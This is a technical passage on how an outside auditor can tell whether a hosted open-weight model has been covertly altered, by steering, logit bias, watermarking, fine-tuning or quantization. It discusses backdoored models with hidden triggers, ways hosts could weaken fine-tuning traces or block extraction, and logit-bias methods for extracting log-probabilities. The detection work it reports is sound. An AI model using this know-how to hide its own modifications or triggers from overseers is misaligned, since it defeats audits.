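Detecting the bias on "bridge" takes few samples. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and an 80% chance of success, the auditor needs about 60 samples to tell a probability of 0.07 from 0.01, and about 7 to tell 0.65 from 0.20. Measuring the shift accurately is more expensive. The clean copy's probability is known exactly, so the error comes from the host's samples. With n samples, the standard error of the log-odds is about

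1 / √(n·p′(1 − p′)).

The auditor needs about 1,500 samples to measure the shift to within ±0.2 with 95% confidence where p′ is 0.07, and about 420 where p′ is 0.65. The auditor needs this accuracy in several contexts to check whether the shift is constant.

Rare words are even harder to measure. If "viaduct" has a probability of one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Asking a question that makes the relevant words likely, such as "Choose one at random: bridge, viaduct, tunnel, ferry", reduces the number of samples needed. A logit bias on "bridge" leaves the proportions of the other three relative to one another unchanged, whereas a steering vector might well raise the probability of "viaduct" too.

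Generated text can also reveal top-k and top-p cut-offs. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts with many plausible next words, including one that asks for random nouns and another that asks for random adverbs. If a service uses top-k with k = 40, both prompts eventually produce exactly 40 different words. If it uses top-p, the two counts usually differ, because the probability is spread over many more nouns than adverbs. When k words are equally likely, about 2k·ln k samples will nearly always include all of them, which is 295 samples for k = 40.

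In tests with 100 settings of k between 1 and 500 for each of four models, the method estimated k exactly in at most 44% of cases but came within 5 of the true value in 71% to 81%.

To estimate p, they used sentences that end just before a month or a date. If only nine months ever appear, and the nine most likely months have a combined probability of 0.88 in a reference model, then p is at most about 0.88. With GPT-2 as both the target and the reference, 93% of estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, but only 23% were when GPT-2 was the reference for GPT-3. The auditor in the bridge case has the right reference model, so the error in the estimate should be small unless the host has also changed something else.

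Ippolito and colleagues also tried the method on ChatGPT. When they repeatedly asked it to roll a twenty-sided die, it produced only 14 of the 20 possible results. Their four estimates of p ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, but they could not check them. Temperature combined with top-p would have distorted the estimates, and a service that reuses stored replies could appear to always choose the most likely token. Later tests, such as the rank test of Zhu and colleagues, detect changes in temperature and top-p but don't estimate the settings, so the counting method remains useful for attribution.

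### Watermarks as a logit bias

An honest host may also alter token choices to watermark its text. Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* states that Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support marking and the company is adding it to older ones. OpenAI's watermarking is mainly for images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). An auditor who finds unexplained shifts in log-odds has to consider a watermark first.

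Watermarks in the Red-Green family add a logit bias that changes at every token. The software hashes the last few tokens with a secret key to get an apparently random number, which it uses to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. It then adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token. "Bridge" might be green after "the old" and red after "an old". Steering, by contrast, should shift the logits in similar ways after texts with similar meanings.

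Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, turned this into a test that needs only text. They asked a model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3" with a random word from a list of four fruits. They took about 100 replies for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings and nine digits, and used them to estimate the log-odds of the most common fruit. A watermark that depends only on the last few tokens should shift these log-odds the same way for every opening followed by the same digits. Without a watermark, the digits should make no consistent difference. They used a permutation test to check whether the pattern was stronger than chance.

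The test detected every Red-Green watermark tried on open models, at an estimated cost of under three dollars per run. It found no evidence of one in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Other watermarks don't change the average probabilities. In one family, the software picks a random starting point in a fixed key, and the key then determines every draw. With 256 starting points, one prompt can produce at most 256 different replies, so 1,000 requests yield about 251. An unmarked model would give nearly 1,000 if the replies were long enough. Comparing average log-odds would not reveal this kind of watermark, but Gloaguen and colleagues detect it from the lack of variety in the replies.

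The Red-Green test was much less reliable on a real service. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied it to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks, and detected no watermark in any of ten configurations. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which runs a keyed tournament between candidate tokens and, like a Red-Green watermark, favours different words depending on the context. SynthID-Text also leaves a token unmarked if the same context has already occurred. In the test, the model copies digits from the prompt, so if the software counts the prompt as earlier text, it switches the watermark off where the test measures it.

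Desyatirikov confirmed on an open model that this one software change hides the watermark from the test. Whether Anthropic's software works this way is unknown. In a redesigned test, the model received a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and had to write it without them, so that the final context was new. The nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit.

The test measured how much the share of the most common fruit varied with the last digit, after an adjustment for the opening. In September 2026 this range was 0.57 for Fable, 0.12 for Sonnet 5 and 0.07 for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic did not list Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 as watermarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused requests with some digits more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. An open model with no watermark reached 0.59 on the same test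 because its choice of fruit depended on the last digit.

A comparison over time was more informative. By November, Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked. Sonnet 5's range had risen from 0.12 to 0.47 on identical prompts, with no refusals, and each digit had a very similar effect on it as on Fable. Haiku 4.5 had barely changed, which remains unexplained. The Sonnet result is good evidence of a watermark, even though the main test statistic fell in a range the plan treated as inconclusive.

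In the bridge case, too, if the host's model depends on context in an unusual way, the best comparison is with the same model before the change. A clean copy of the published weights comes close to that. A different model from the same developer is a weaker comparison because its output probabilities may differ for unrelated reasons.

### A bias leaves the space of possible logits

If a service returns enough log-probabilities, the auditor can also use the geometry of the readout. The readout matrix W turns the d numbers in the last hidden state h into v logits, z = Wh, so the logits always lie in a d-dimensional subspace of v-dimensional space. In Llama-3 8B, d is 4,096 and v is 128,256. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) calls this subspace the model's image and uses it to identify models and study updates.

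For example, suppose a model has a hidden state h of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0) for "bridge", (0, 1) for "river", (1, 1) for "cable" and (0, 0) for "chilli". For any h, the log-odds of "cable" against "chilli" equal the sum of the log-odds of "bridge" and "river" against "chilli".

| | "bridge" | "river" | "cable" | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
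| Clean copy, h = (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Steering adds (2, 0) to h | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Logit bias of 2 on "bridge" | 3 | 2 | 3 | No |

Steering and the bias have the same effect on "bridge", but only the bias breaks the rule. A hidden prompt or a change to an earlier layer would change h and, like steering, keep the rule. Retraining W would change the rule. Changing the temperature keeps the rule, because it multiplies all three values by the same factor.

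With Llama-3 8B, the auditor can use somewhat more than 4,096 log-probabilities from one output to find the h that fits best, then check whether that h also predicts the remaining log-probabilities. If the host has added a bias to "bridge", no h fits exactly. When the auditor fits h to the full list of log-probabilities, most of the error falls on the biased token. For an average token, the error there is about 97% of the bias (1 − 4,096/128,256), so the auditor can identify the token and estimate the size of the bias. This error is the same in every context, whereas a frequency penalty leaves errors on the words that have already appeared, and these grow with each repetition.

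The one exception is when the host gives every token a bias equal to its entry in λWv, which keeps the logits in the subspace. This is the same computation as adding λv to the last hidden state, so there is no difference to detect.

### Which updates the test can tell apart

Finlayson and colleagues interpret changes as follows:

| What changes | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update |
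| The logits but not the image | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of part of the model |
| The image, by a low-rank amount | A LoRA update |
| The image | Full fine-tuning |

Steering isn't in their table, but it belongs in the second row, with prompts and partial fine-tuning. The test therefore can't separate steering from its most likely alternatives.

The third row is of limited use because an adapter changes the image only if the host applies it to W, and hosts commonly apply adapters to earlier layers instead. Finlayson and colleagues also left to future work an efficient method for detecting low-rank changes.

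Logit bias isn't in the table either. An auditor who had only mapped the model's image (the space its outputs span) before and after a bias was added might mistake the bias for an adapter, because the bias adds at most one dimension to that space. The constant error on one token would distinguish the bias from an adapter.

Finlayson and colleagues showed that the image is very sensitive to changes in W. They compared outputs from one training checkpoint of the small model Pythia-70M with the images of neighbouring checkpoints and of similar models. The outputs fitted only the image of the checkpoint that had produced them. If a host has done even a little full fine-tuning, its outputs should no longer fit the published W. The host can keep them fitting by leaving W unchanged while it trains the rest of the model.

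The test needs far more log-probabilities than services normally return at once. Finlayson and colleagues got around this by using the logit bias that some services let users set. The user adds a large bias to a few chosen tokens to push them into the list of most likely tokens, then subtracts the bias's effect from the returned values. For a service like GPT-3.5 Turbo that returned five log-probabilities per request, they estimated that one complete output would take 20,000 requests, or about 800 once the image was known. The auditor in the bridge case already knows W, so the lower estimate applies. For a closed model, the auditor has to map the image first, at an estimated cost of $410 to $2,724 depending on how noisy the service is.

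If the service calculates log-probabilities from the raw logits, as vLLM does by default, the geometric test can't detect a logit bias because the host adds the bias after that calculation. A bias set by the user doesn't change the log-probabilities either, so users can't use it to obtain more of them. Providers can also block these methods deliberately. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) suggests removing the logit-bias option or replacing it with a list of banned tokens. It also describes adding random noise to make the model look wider than it is.

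### Ellipses and token rankings

Most models rescale the hidden state just before the readout, which places it on a sphere. The readout then stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this ellipse to identify which model produced a single output. The auditor reverses the readout and checks whether the result has length 1. In a test on four open models, each output was always several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to those of the other models.

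Checking whether the output lies on the ellipse is a stricter test than checking whether it lies in the subspace. The stricter test still can't detect ordinary steering, because a vector added to the residual stream before the final rescaling leaves the output on the ellipse. A vector added after the rescaling would usually move the output off the ellipse but keep it in the subspace. That would be an unusual place to steer, but an output in the subspace and off the ellipse would be a fairly specific sign of it.

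The ellipse can also reveal the temperature if the host applies it before returning the values. In models whose final rescaling has no added constant, such as Llama, the length becomes 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 gives a length of 2. Quantization should have no effect as long as the host leaves the readout at full precision, which Finlayson and colleagues say is usual.

The ellipse's main advantage is that it is hard for an outsider to forge. Collecting enough outputs to reconstruct it would cost an estimated $150,000 for a model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation alone would take thousands of years with the paper's method. This difficulty helps when a provider denies that its closed model produced an output. It matters less in the bridge case, where anyone can compute the ellipse from the published weights.

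*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the tokens, without their probabilities, to identify a model. A model can't produce every order, because a few hidden numbers determine all the logits. For example, with seven tokens and three hidden numbers, only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur. In a real model, the share is vanishingly small, and another model is extremely unlikely to be able to produce the same long ranking.

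If a service lets users ban tokens, the auditor can obtain a ranking by recording the most likely token, banning it and repeating the request. Short rankings aren't enough. Finlayson and colleagues needed the top 2,481 tokens to tell one ranking of Olmo 3 8B from the rankings that its instruction-trained version could produce. They suggest using d tokens to be safe, which is 4,096 for this model.

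Steering, hidden prompts and changes to earlier layers produce token rankings that are possible under the published W. Temperature doesn't change the ranking. A logit bias that moves "bridge" from 5,000th to 100th place would probably produce an impossible ranking, although the paper doesn't test this.

The method may be too sensitive for routine audits. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, none of the 100 full rankings the researchers tested was still possible. Lowering the precision of the weights also changed the signature completely, so an honest host that rounded the readout would fail. Noise from batching might have a similar effect by swapping nearly tied tokens. The researchers ran the models themselves, so their experiments don't show how often an honest commercial service would fail.

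### When the bias depends on the text

A host can vary the bias during generation. vLLM's *Logits Processors* describes modules that can adjust the logits at each step, and a host can write its own. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) use such adjustments to control reading level, politeness and toxicity. They call this steering, but it modifies the logits rather than the residual stream.

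The method first compares texts with and without the wanted quality and scores each token by how typical it is of that quality. At every step, it takes the model's most likely tokens and adds a constant δ to the logits of those with the highest scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model classified 84.5% of the texts as having the intended reading level, compared with 37.1% for prompting. This Llama model had no instruction training, which probably put prompting at a disadvantage.

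A host could raise the probabilities of words according to how typical they are of texts about bridges. "Bridge", "viaduct" and "cable" would all become more likely, but only where they were plausible. The shifts would spread to related words and vary with the text, as they do under steering. Text samples would probably not be accurate enough to distinguish this method from steering.

Log-probabilities could still distinguish steering from the bonus if the service returned values computed after the bonus was added. The log-odds of "bridge" against a word that never gets the bonus would shift by either 0 or δ, while steering should produce many different shifts. Adding the bonus would also generally move the logits out of the subspace to which the model's output layer confines them.

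Few services return enough log-probabilities for the geometric tests, which need thousands per output. Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints in the OpenRouter survey returned any. Testing for a simple bias takes only a handful, because the auditor can choose prompts for which "bridge", "viaduct" and "tunnel" are all among the most likely next words, and check whether the log-probability of "bridge" rises by the same amount relative to each of the other two on every prompt.

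## Can steering be told apart from fine-tuning and quantization?

Suppose the auditor has found no trace of a hidden prompt and has ruled out a simple logit bias, because the log-odds have risen for "viaduct" and "cable" as well as "bridge". The host may have steered the model or changed its weights. An outside auditor can't distinguish one form of steering from a weight change, because the two are the same calculation, but other forms leave some clues. Quantization also changes the weights, but it is much easier to rule out as the cause of a fixation.

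### A steering vector stored in the weights

A linear layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. If the host adds a steering vector v with strength m to the result, the output is

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv).

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a different bias. Xu and colleagues use this identity to treat steering as a special case of a weight update. For example, let Wh = (3, 2), b = (0, 1), v = (1, 0) and m = 2. A host that steers computes (3, 3) and then adds (2, 0), which gives (5, 3). A host that has changed the bias to (2, 1) adds it to (3, 2) and also gets (5, 3). The results match for every input, so the later layers receive the same numbers and each token has the same probability under both hosts.

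No outside test can tell these hosts apart, however many questions the auditor asks and even if both services return every log-probability. Any difference in rounding would be hard to distinguish from the noise that batching causes. The hosts differ only in where they keep the vector, so a hash of the weights file would reveal the second host's change but not the first's.

Steering is exactly equivalent to adding a bias only if the host adds the same vector at every token position in every request. A bias can't apply only to the reply or only to one customer. Many open-weight models, including Llama, have no bias terms in the relevant layers, so the host would have to add one and adapt the software that loads the model. Some models also rescale a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which would alter a bias placed before that step.

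Clamping isn't equivalent to changing a bias, because the amount it adds depends on how active the feature already is. A bias that matched it in the chilli recipe would be too strong in a sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge, where the feature is already more active. Gated steering also depends on the input. These differences are of limited use to the auditor, because an adapter's effect depends on the input too, and a host could train one to imitate either method.

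Increasing the strength of a change doesn't separate the causes either. Xu and colleagues trained a steering vector, a LoRA adapter and an ordinary update to one layer's weights for the same concepts, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They then scaled each change by a factor m. Each question had two matched answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite, and they measured the difference between the answers' log-probabilities. This difference grew roughly in proportion to m at first and then levelled off for all three methods. The combined probability of the two answers, their measure of whether the model could still do the task, was highest near m = 0 and fell as the change got stronger. If the bridge fixation grows over several weeks and the text gets clumsier, the host could be turning up a vector or an adapter.

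### Adapters that behave like vectors

Fine-tuning can unintentionally produce something close to a steering vector. A LoRA adapter adds BAh to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input. If BAh points in the same direction for nearly every h, the adapter is in effect steering the model, perhaps with a strength that varies from token to token.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that this happens in practice. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that required it to infer something the training data never stated. In one task, the model learned to pick the risky option in invented scenarios and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking. In another, it learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and had to name the city.

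Wang and colleagues then recorded the vector that a single-layer adapter added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, meaning they lay along nearly the same line. Adding this direction at a fixed strength reproduced some of the adapter's effect, but less reliably. Vectors that they trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better, except on a task with a hidden trigger. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that a single vector extracted from an adapter's effect on the activations recovered the fine-tuned behaviour on held-out tests.

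The most surprising result came from the trigger task, in which the model had to choose the risky option only if the trigger appeared in the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a vector for this and added it at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was there. On new examples like those in the training data, the model followed the rule almost perfectly. The vector probably changes the queries of later attention heads so that they pick up the trigger if it is present and nothing otherwise. When the researchers restored the original queries, the effect disappeared. Neither the vector nor the adapter taught the model to report that it had a trigger.

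A constant vector could therefore make a model fixate on bridges only when it is asked about travel, without a gate, a prompt or a change to the weights. This also makes following a precise rule weaker evidence of a hidden prompt, at least when the rule has a single trigger.

### Where a vector falls short of fine-tuning

Any fine-tuned model can be described as a steered one if the steering may differ at every token. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, define the required shift at a layer as

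δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).

By definition, adding δh to the original model's activations reproduces the fine-tuned model's activations exactly. This is not very informative unless we also know how simple δh can be.

Adila and colleagues show that, for small changes, steering the input to an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) has an effect of nearly the same form as changing the MLP's weights. The one missing term comes from the MLP's last matrix, and steering after the MLP can supply it. The equivalence is first-order, so it may fail for large changes.

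They also identify a lasting difference between fine-tuning and steering, since each can produce some functions that the other can't. A layer passes its input x along unchanged and adds a computed part F(x), so its output is x + F(x). Fine-tuning can change F(x) but not the copy of x. Steering after the layer acts on the sum and generally can't treat the two parts separately.

Adila and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks of reading, reasoning and mathematics. Their main method adds an input-dependent shift at every layer. Its average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, and it came similarly close on open-ended instructions. With one constant vector per layer, accuracy fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average, and by 11.8 points for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test with long nested lists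 of operations. The input-dependent method is so flexible that it is closer to an adapter than to steering in the usual sense. Two models can also have similar accuracy but give different answers, so these scores don't show that an auditor would fail to tell them apart.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, calculate a vector from an existing adapter instead of training one. If s is the adapter's strength and h′(x, s) the resulting hidden state on input x, then for small s

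h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · ∂h′/∂s(x, 0).

The derivative gives the direction in which the adapter begins to push the hidden state. It varies with the input, so averaging it over many prompts gives a constant vector. Using this vector in place of the adapter introduces two errors. One comes from the curvature of h′, and its bound grows with the square of the strength s. The other depends on how much the derivative varies between prompts.

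Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for three writing habits on three models of up to 7 billion parameters and used classifiers to check the output for each habit. The table gives the share of answers that showed each habit, averaged over the models and over tests of the habits alone and in combination. The results in the first two columns come from a merging method designed to make the adapters easier to approximate with vectors.

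| Habit | Merged adapters | Vectors derived from adapters | Difference-of-means vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate analogies | 74.8% | 19.8% | 2.1% |
| Bullet points | 94.4% | 65.9% | 42.9% |
| Sophisticated language | 70.6% | 53.6% | 37.3% |
| Average | 79.9% | 46.4% | 27.4% |

With a standard way of merging the adapters, the averages were 78.2% for the adapters and 42.6% for the derived vectors. The comparison slightly favours the adapters, because they acted on every layer and the vectors on only one. Still, the gap was much larger for analogies, which the model has to sustain through a whole answer, than for bullet points or archaic vocabulary. If the host's model explained every recipe from start to finish as a bridge-building project, an adapter would be a more likely cause than a single vector.

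These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who used single-layer adapters and tested them mostly on tasks that required a choice or a short answer. An adapter can behave like a vector on such tasks without doing so in long, open-ended text.

### What narrow training leaves behind

The similarity between fine-tuning and steering also appears inside models trained on a single subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on invented documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, six to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

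The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the texts. Although the texts were unrelated to the training, when the researchers converted the average differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training subject. They also amplified the difference by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations. When they then asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model gave a reply about coffee for a cat.

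The researchers tested how informative the differences were by giving them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5. With these results and five questions to each pair of models, it identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The first investigator got the details mostly right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

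So training on bridges could leave a nearly constant "bridge" shift inside the model, much like a steering vector. An auditor who finds such a shift in the activations therefore hasn't proved steering. An outside auditor may miss the shift altogether, since the chat-only investigator's low score suggests that these shifts often have little visible effect on unrelated answers. If bridges regularly appear in recipes and tax advice, that is modest evidence for steering over ordinary narrow training, although a host could also train the model to behave this way.

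A host can also weaken the trace by mixing other data into the training set. Adding a tenth as much ordinary web text reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average score was too low to count as identifying the subject. In some cases the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad training, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If all the training texts share a subject, the model can improve its predictions by always assuming that subject.

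An auditor who has both sets of weights can look for fine-tuning without running any text through the models. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and break the difference down into its main directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of the layer's input along one direction, v, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u, to the layer's output. The σ values rank the terms by size. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 output directions from two matrices in every layer and monitor how closely the model's activations align with each one. They flag an input if the alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

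On 13 models with hidden triggers, the method detected 44% to 100% of the replies in which the trigger was active, with false alarms on less than 1.2% of harmless inputs. On three models trained to forget a subject, it detected 36% to 95% of questions about that subject. It also found training priorities in popular chat models, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. One of these models, OLMo, has public training data, and the researchers traced several findings to that data.

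In the bridge case, this method would reveal an adapter the host had merged into the weights. It would miss a steering vector stored as a bias, because it covers only the matrices. Comparing the biases directly would reveal that vector. Vectors added by the serving code don't change the weights, so neither check would find them.

### Clues from outside

An auditor without the weights can still check how many of the model's habits have changed. A bridge vector pushes in one direction, while fine-tuning can alter many habits independently. Suppose the host's model mentions bridges, uses British spelling where it previously didn't, formats code differently and declines legal questions, all with no loss of quality. Fine-tuning on the host's own data would explain this combination better than a vector, though a long system prompt could also explain it. The evidence is weaker if the changes might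 be side effects, because both methods can cause them. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes full fine-tuning as prone to forgetting and unintended drift. A carelessly built vector also carries more than its intended concept.

New knowledge is a better clue. The false-fact models that Minder and colleagues studied had learned sets of connected claims, for example about how to bake a cake. If the host's model gives the same invented history of a bridge however the auditor phrases the question, and the clean copy doesn't give it, the host has probably trained the model on that history or put it in the input. A vector can add a little information of this kind. Wang and colleagues trained vectors that linked "City 12345" to a real city, and the model could then answer questions about that city. But the model had already learned about the city in training,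 and the researchers added the vector only where the code name appeared. A single vector for the bridge seems unlikely to supply a dozen new dates and names.

The auditor can also check whether the fixation switches on and off. Ostermann and colleagues note that fine-tuning is hard to reverse, unlike methods that leave the weights unchanged. A host can steer one request and not the next by changing a setting. If the same question, sent every few seconds, sometimes gets a fixated answer and sometimes a normal one, a single fine-tuned model is a poor explanation. The pattern would be easy to see in log-probabilities, because the probability of "bridge" as the first token would fall into two clusters.

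A service that alternates between two models is harder to detect from text. Suppose half of the requests reach a model that mentions bridges in 60% of its suggestions, and the other half reach one that does so in 1%. The overall rate is 30.5%, which a single model with a constant rate could also produce. The auditor can separate the two cases by asking for five suggestions in each request. If the suggestions are independent, the constant model gives no bridges in 0.695⁵ ≈ 16% of replies, while the alternating service gives none in about 48%. But one bridge may make another in the same reply more likely, or less likely if the model avoids repeating itself, so the auditor should compare the result with a clean copy of the model steered with a constant bridge vector.

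A change in behaviour that comes and goes between requests doesn't prove steering. The host may be sending requests to two different copies of the model, adding a hidden prompt to only some requests, or swapping adapters. Serving software can keep many small adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request, so fine-tuning through adapters is almost as easy to switch on and off as steering. The host can also scale an adapter up or down, so a fixation that appears at several strengths could come from either steering or an adapter.

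A change partway through a reply points more specifically to steering. Serving software normally uses one fine-tuning adapter for a whole request, but it can easily start or stop adding a vector at any token. If the model always stops mentioning bridges after about 200 tokens, whatever the question, steering is a more likely cause than an adapter. A logit bias with the same schedule could also explain the change.

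### How quantization changes the weights

Providers quantize models to save memory and money. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and slightly more than 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Zhu and colleagues point out that providers have an incentive to serve quantized models without disclosing it. Tests run by outsiders often fail to detect 8-bit quantization.

In a simple 4-bit scheme, the software takes a small block of weights, divides the range between the largest positive and negative values into equal steps, and rounds each weight to the nearest step. Take the four weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, with steps of 0.10:

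| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Stored as | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Restored | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Error | 0 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The effect of these errors depends on the input. With the input (1, 2, 1, −1), the original weights give 0.13 and the rounded ones give 0.20, which is 0.07 too high. With (1, −1, 2, 1), the original weights give 1.28 and the rounded ones give 1.20, which is 0.08 too low. A steering vector would have moved both results by the same amount in the same direction. With 8 bits, the steps are about 18 times smaller, and so are the largest possible errors.

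Real formats are more elaborate. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes those in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Its older 4-bit format treats all layers alike and gives each block of, say, 32 weights its own scale. The newer one also compresses the scales and keeps more bits for sensitive parts such as attention layers, and it generally stayed closer to the original model at a similar size. Two hosts that both advertise "4-bit" can therefore serve measurably different models.

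### Which answers rounding changes

Quantization changes many individual answers while leaving the average score almost the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared six quantization schemes with 16-bit models. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or the reverse. In a hypothetical example from *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a model scores 75% both before and after quantization, even though 15% of its answers go from right to wrong, because another 15% go from wrong to right.

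Quantization mostly changes answers the model was already unsure about. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reviews earlier work in which 4-bit models lost confidence mainly on questions where the full model already had little. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized versions of ten models and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The 4-bit models changed 4 to 6 times as many answers as the 8-bit models.

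Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined single tokens in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The model's top choice changes only if the disturbance is larger than the first token's lead over the second. A small push can reverse the order if "ferry" leads "bridge" by 0.1 in log-odds, but rounding will rarely reverse a lead of 3. Where the lead was small, compression narrowed it about as often as it widened it (the median share was 50.4%). Felicio found that most compression methods move these leads much as random noise of the same overall size would.

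Felicio also gives a simple way to judge the size of the disturbance. The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, or the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The share of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.04 means that about 4% of the top tokens differ. The rule is somewhat less accurate on computer code for some models, and Felicio warns against assuming it holds for adapters or fine-tuning.

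The share of changed benchmark answers can be much lower than the total variation. For the 4-bit version of Teuken-7B on a test of physical common sense, Qamar and colleagues measured a total variation of 0.56, but only 4.8% of the answers changed and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. This doesn't contradict Felicio's rule, because the total variation here covers all possible next tokens after the question, while the score depends only on which of the offered answers the model assigns the highest probability.

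Studies of commercial hosts show similar gaps between benchmark scores and behaviour. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) audited seven hosted versions of open-weight models by repeatedly sending the same restricted questions and counting the answers. Hosts deviated by different amounts, but the size of the deviation had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some deviations mattered more on long tasks. A second measure, based on sequences of output, showed a large loss of fidelity in some cases. In those cases, the success rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, fell as the tasks exposed the agent to more of that loss. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also treats hosted versions of the same model as different services, without claiming to know whether their weights match. Quantization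 may explain some of these differences, but neither study shows that it does.

### Why rounding wouldn't produce a fixation on bridges

Quantization errors could mislead an auditor who asks only a few questions, because the rounded weights are the same every time. If rounding changes the model's answer from "ferry" to "bridge" on one question, it will keep doing so each time that question is asked. On another question, it is about as likely to change the answer from "bridge" to "ferry". The auditor should therefore ask many different questions rather than repeat one.

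Suppose rounding shifts the log-odds of "bridge" by a random amount in each context, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 200 unrelated contexts, the average shift would usually be within about 0.07 of zero. A steering vector that raised the log-odds by 2 on average would be easy to distinguish from rounding.

Symmetric noise slightly raises the average probability of a rare word, because multiplying a small probability by some factor adds more than dividing it by the same factor takes away. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average rises by a factor of about e^(σ²/2). With σ = 0.5, 0.1% would become 0.113%. Raising 0.1% to 4% across many contexts would require a σ of about 2.7, at which a typical shift would multiply or divide the odds by 15. Noise of that size would affect other words too, and the text would probably become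 incoherent long before bridges became its main subject.

Rounding can also act a little like steering, because on average it adds a constant vector to a layer's output. If h̄ is the layer's average input and E is the matrix of rounding errors, that vector is Eh̄. But its direction depends on how thousands of weights happened to round. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with the direction for any particular concept, so hardly any of the shift would be along the direction for bridges.

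Hua and colleagues provide the best evidence that quantization has a directional effect. Across datasets, it made models more biased about as often as less biased, but within a single model, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. Quantization might therefore produce a lasting preference between two options to which the model already gave nearly equal probability, such as a bridge and a ferry as suggestions for a free afternoon. It is a poor explanation for bridges appearing in a chilli recipe, because the clean copy gives them almost no probability there.

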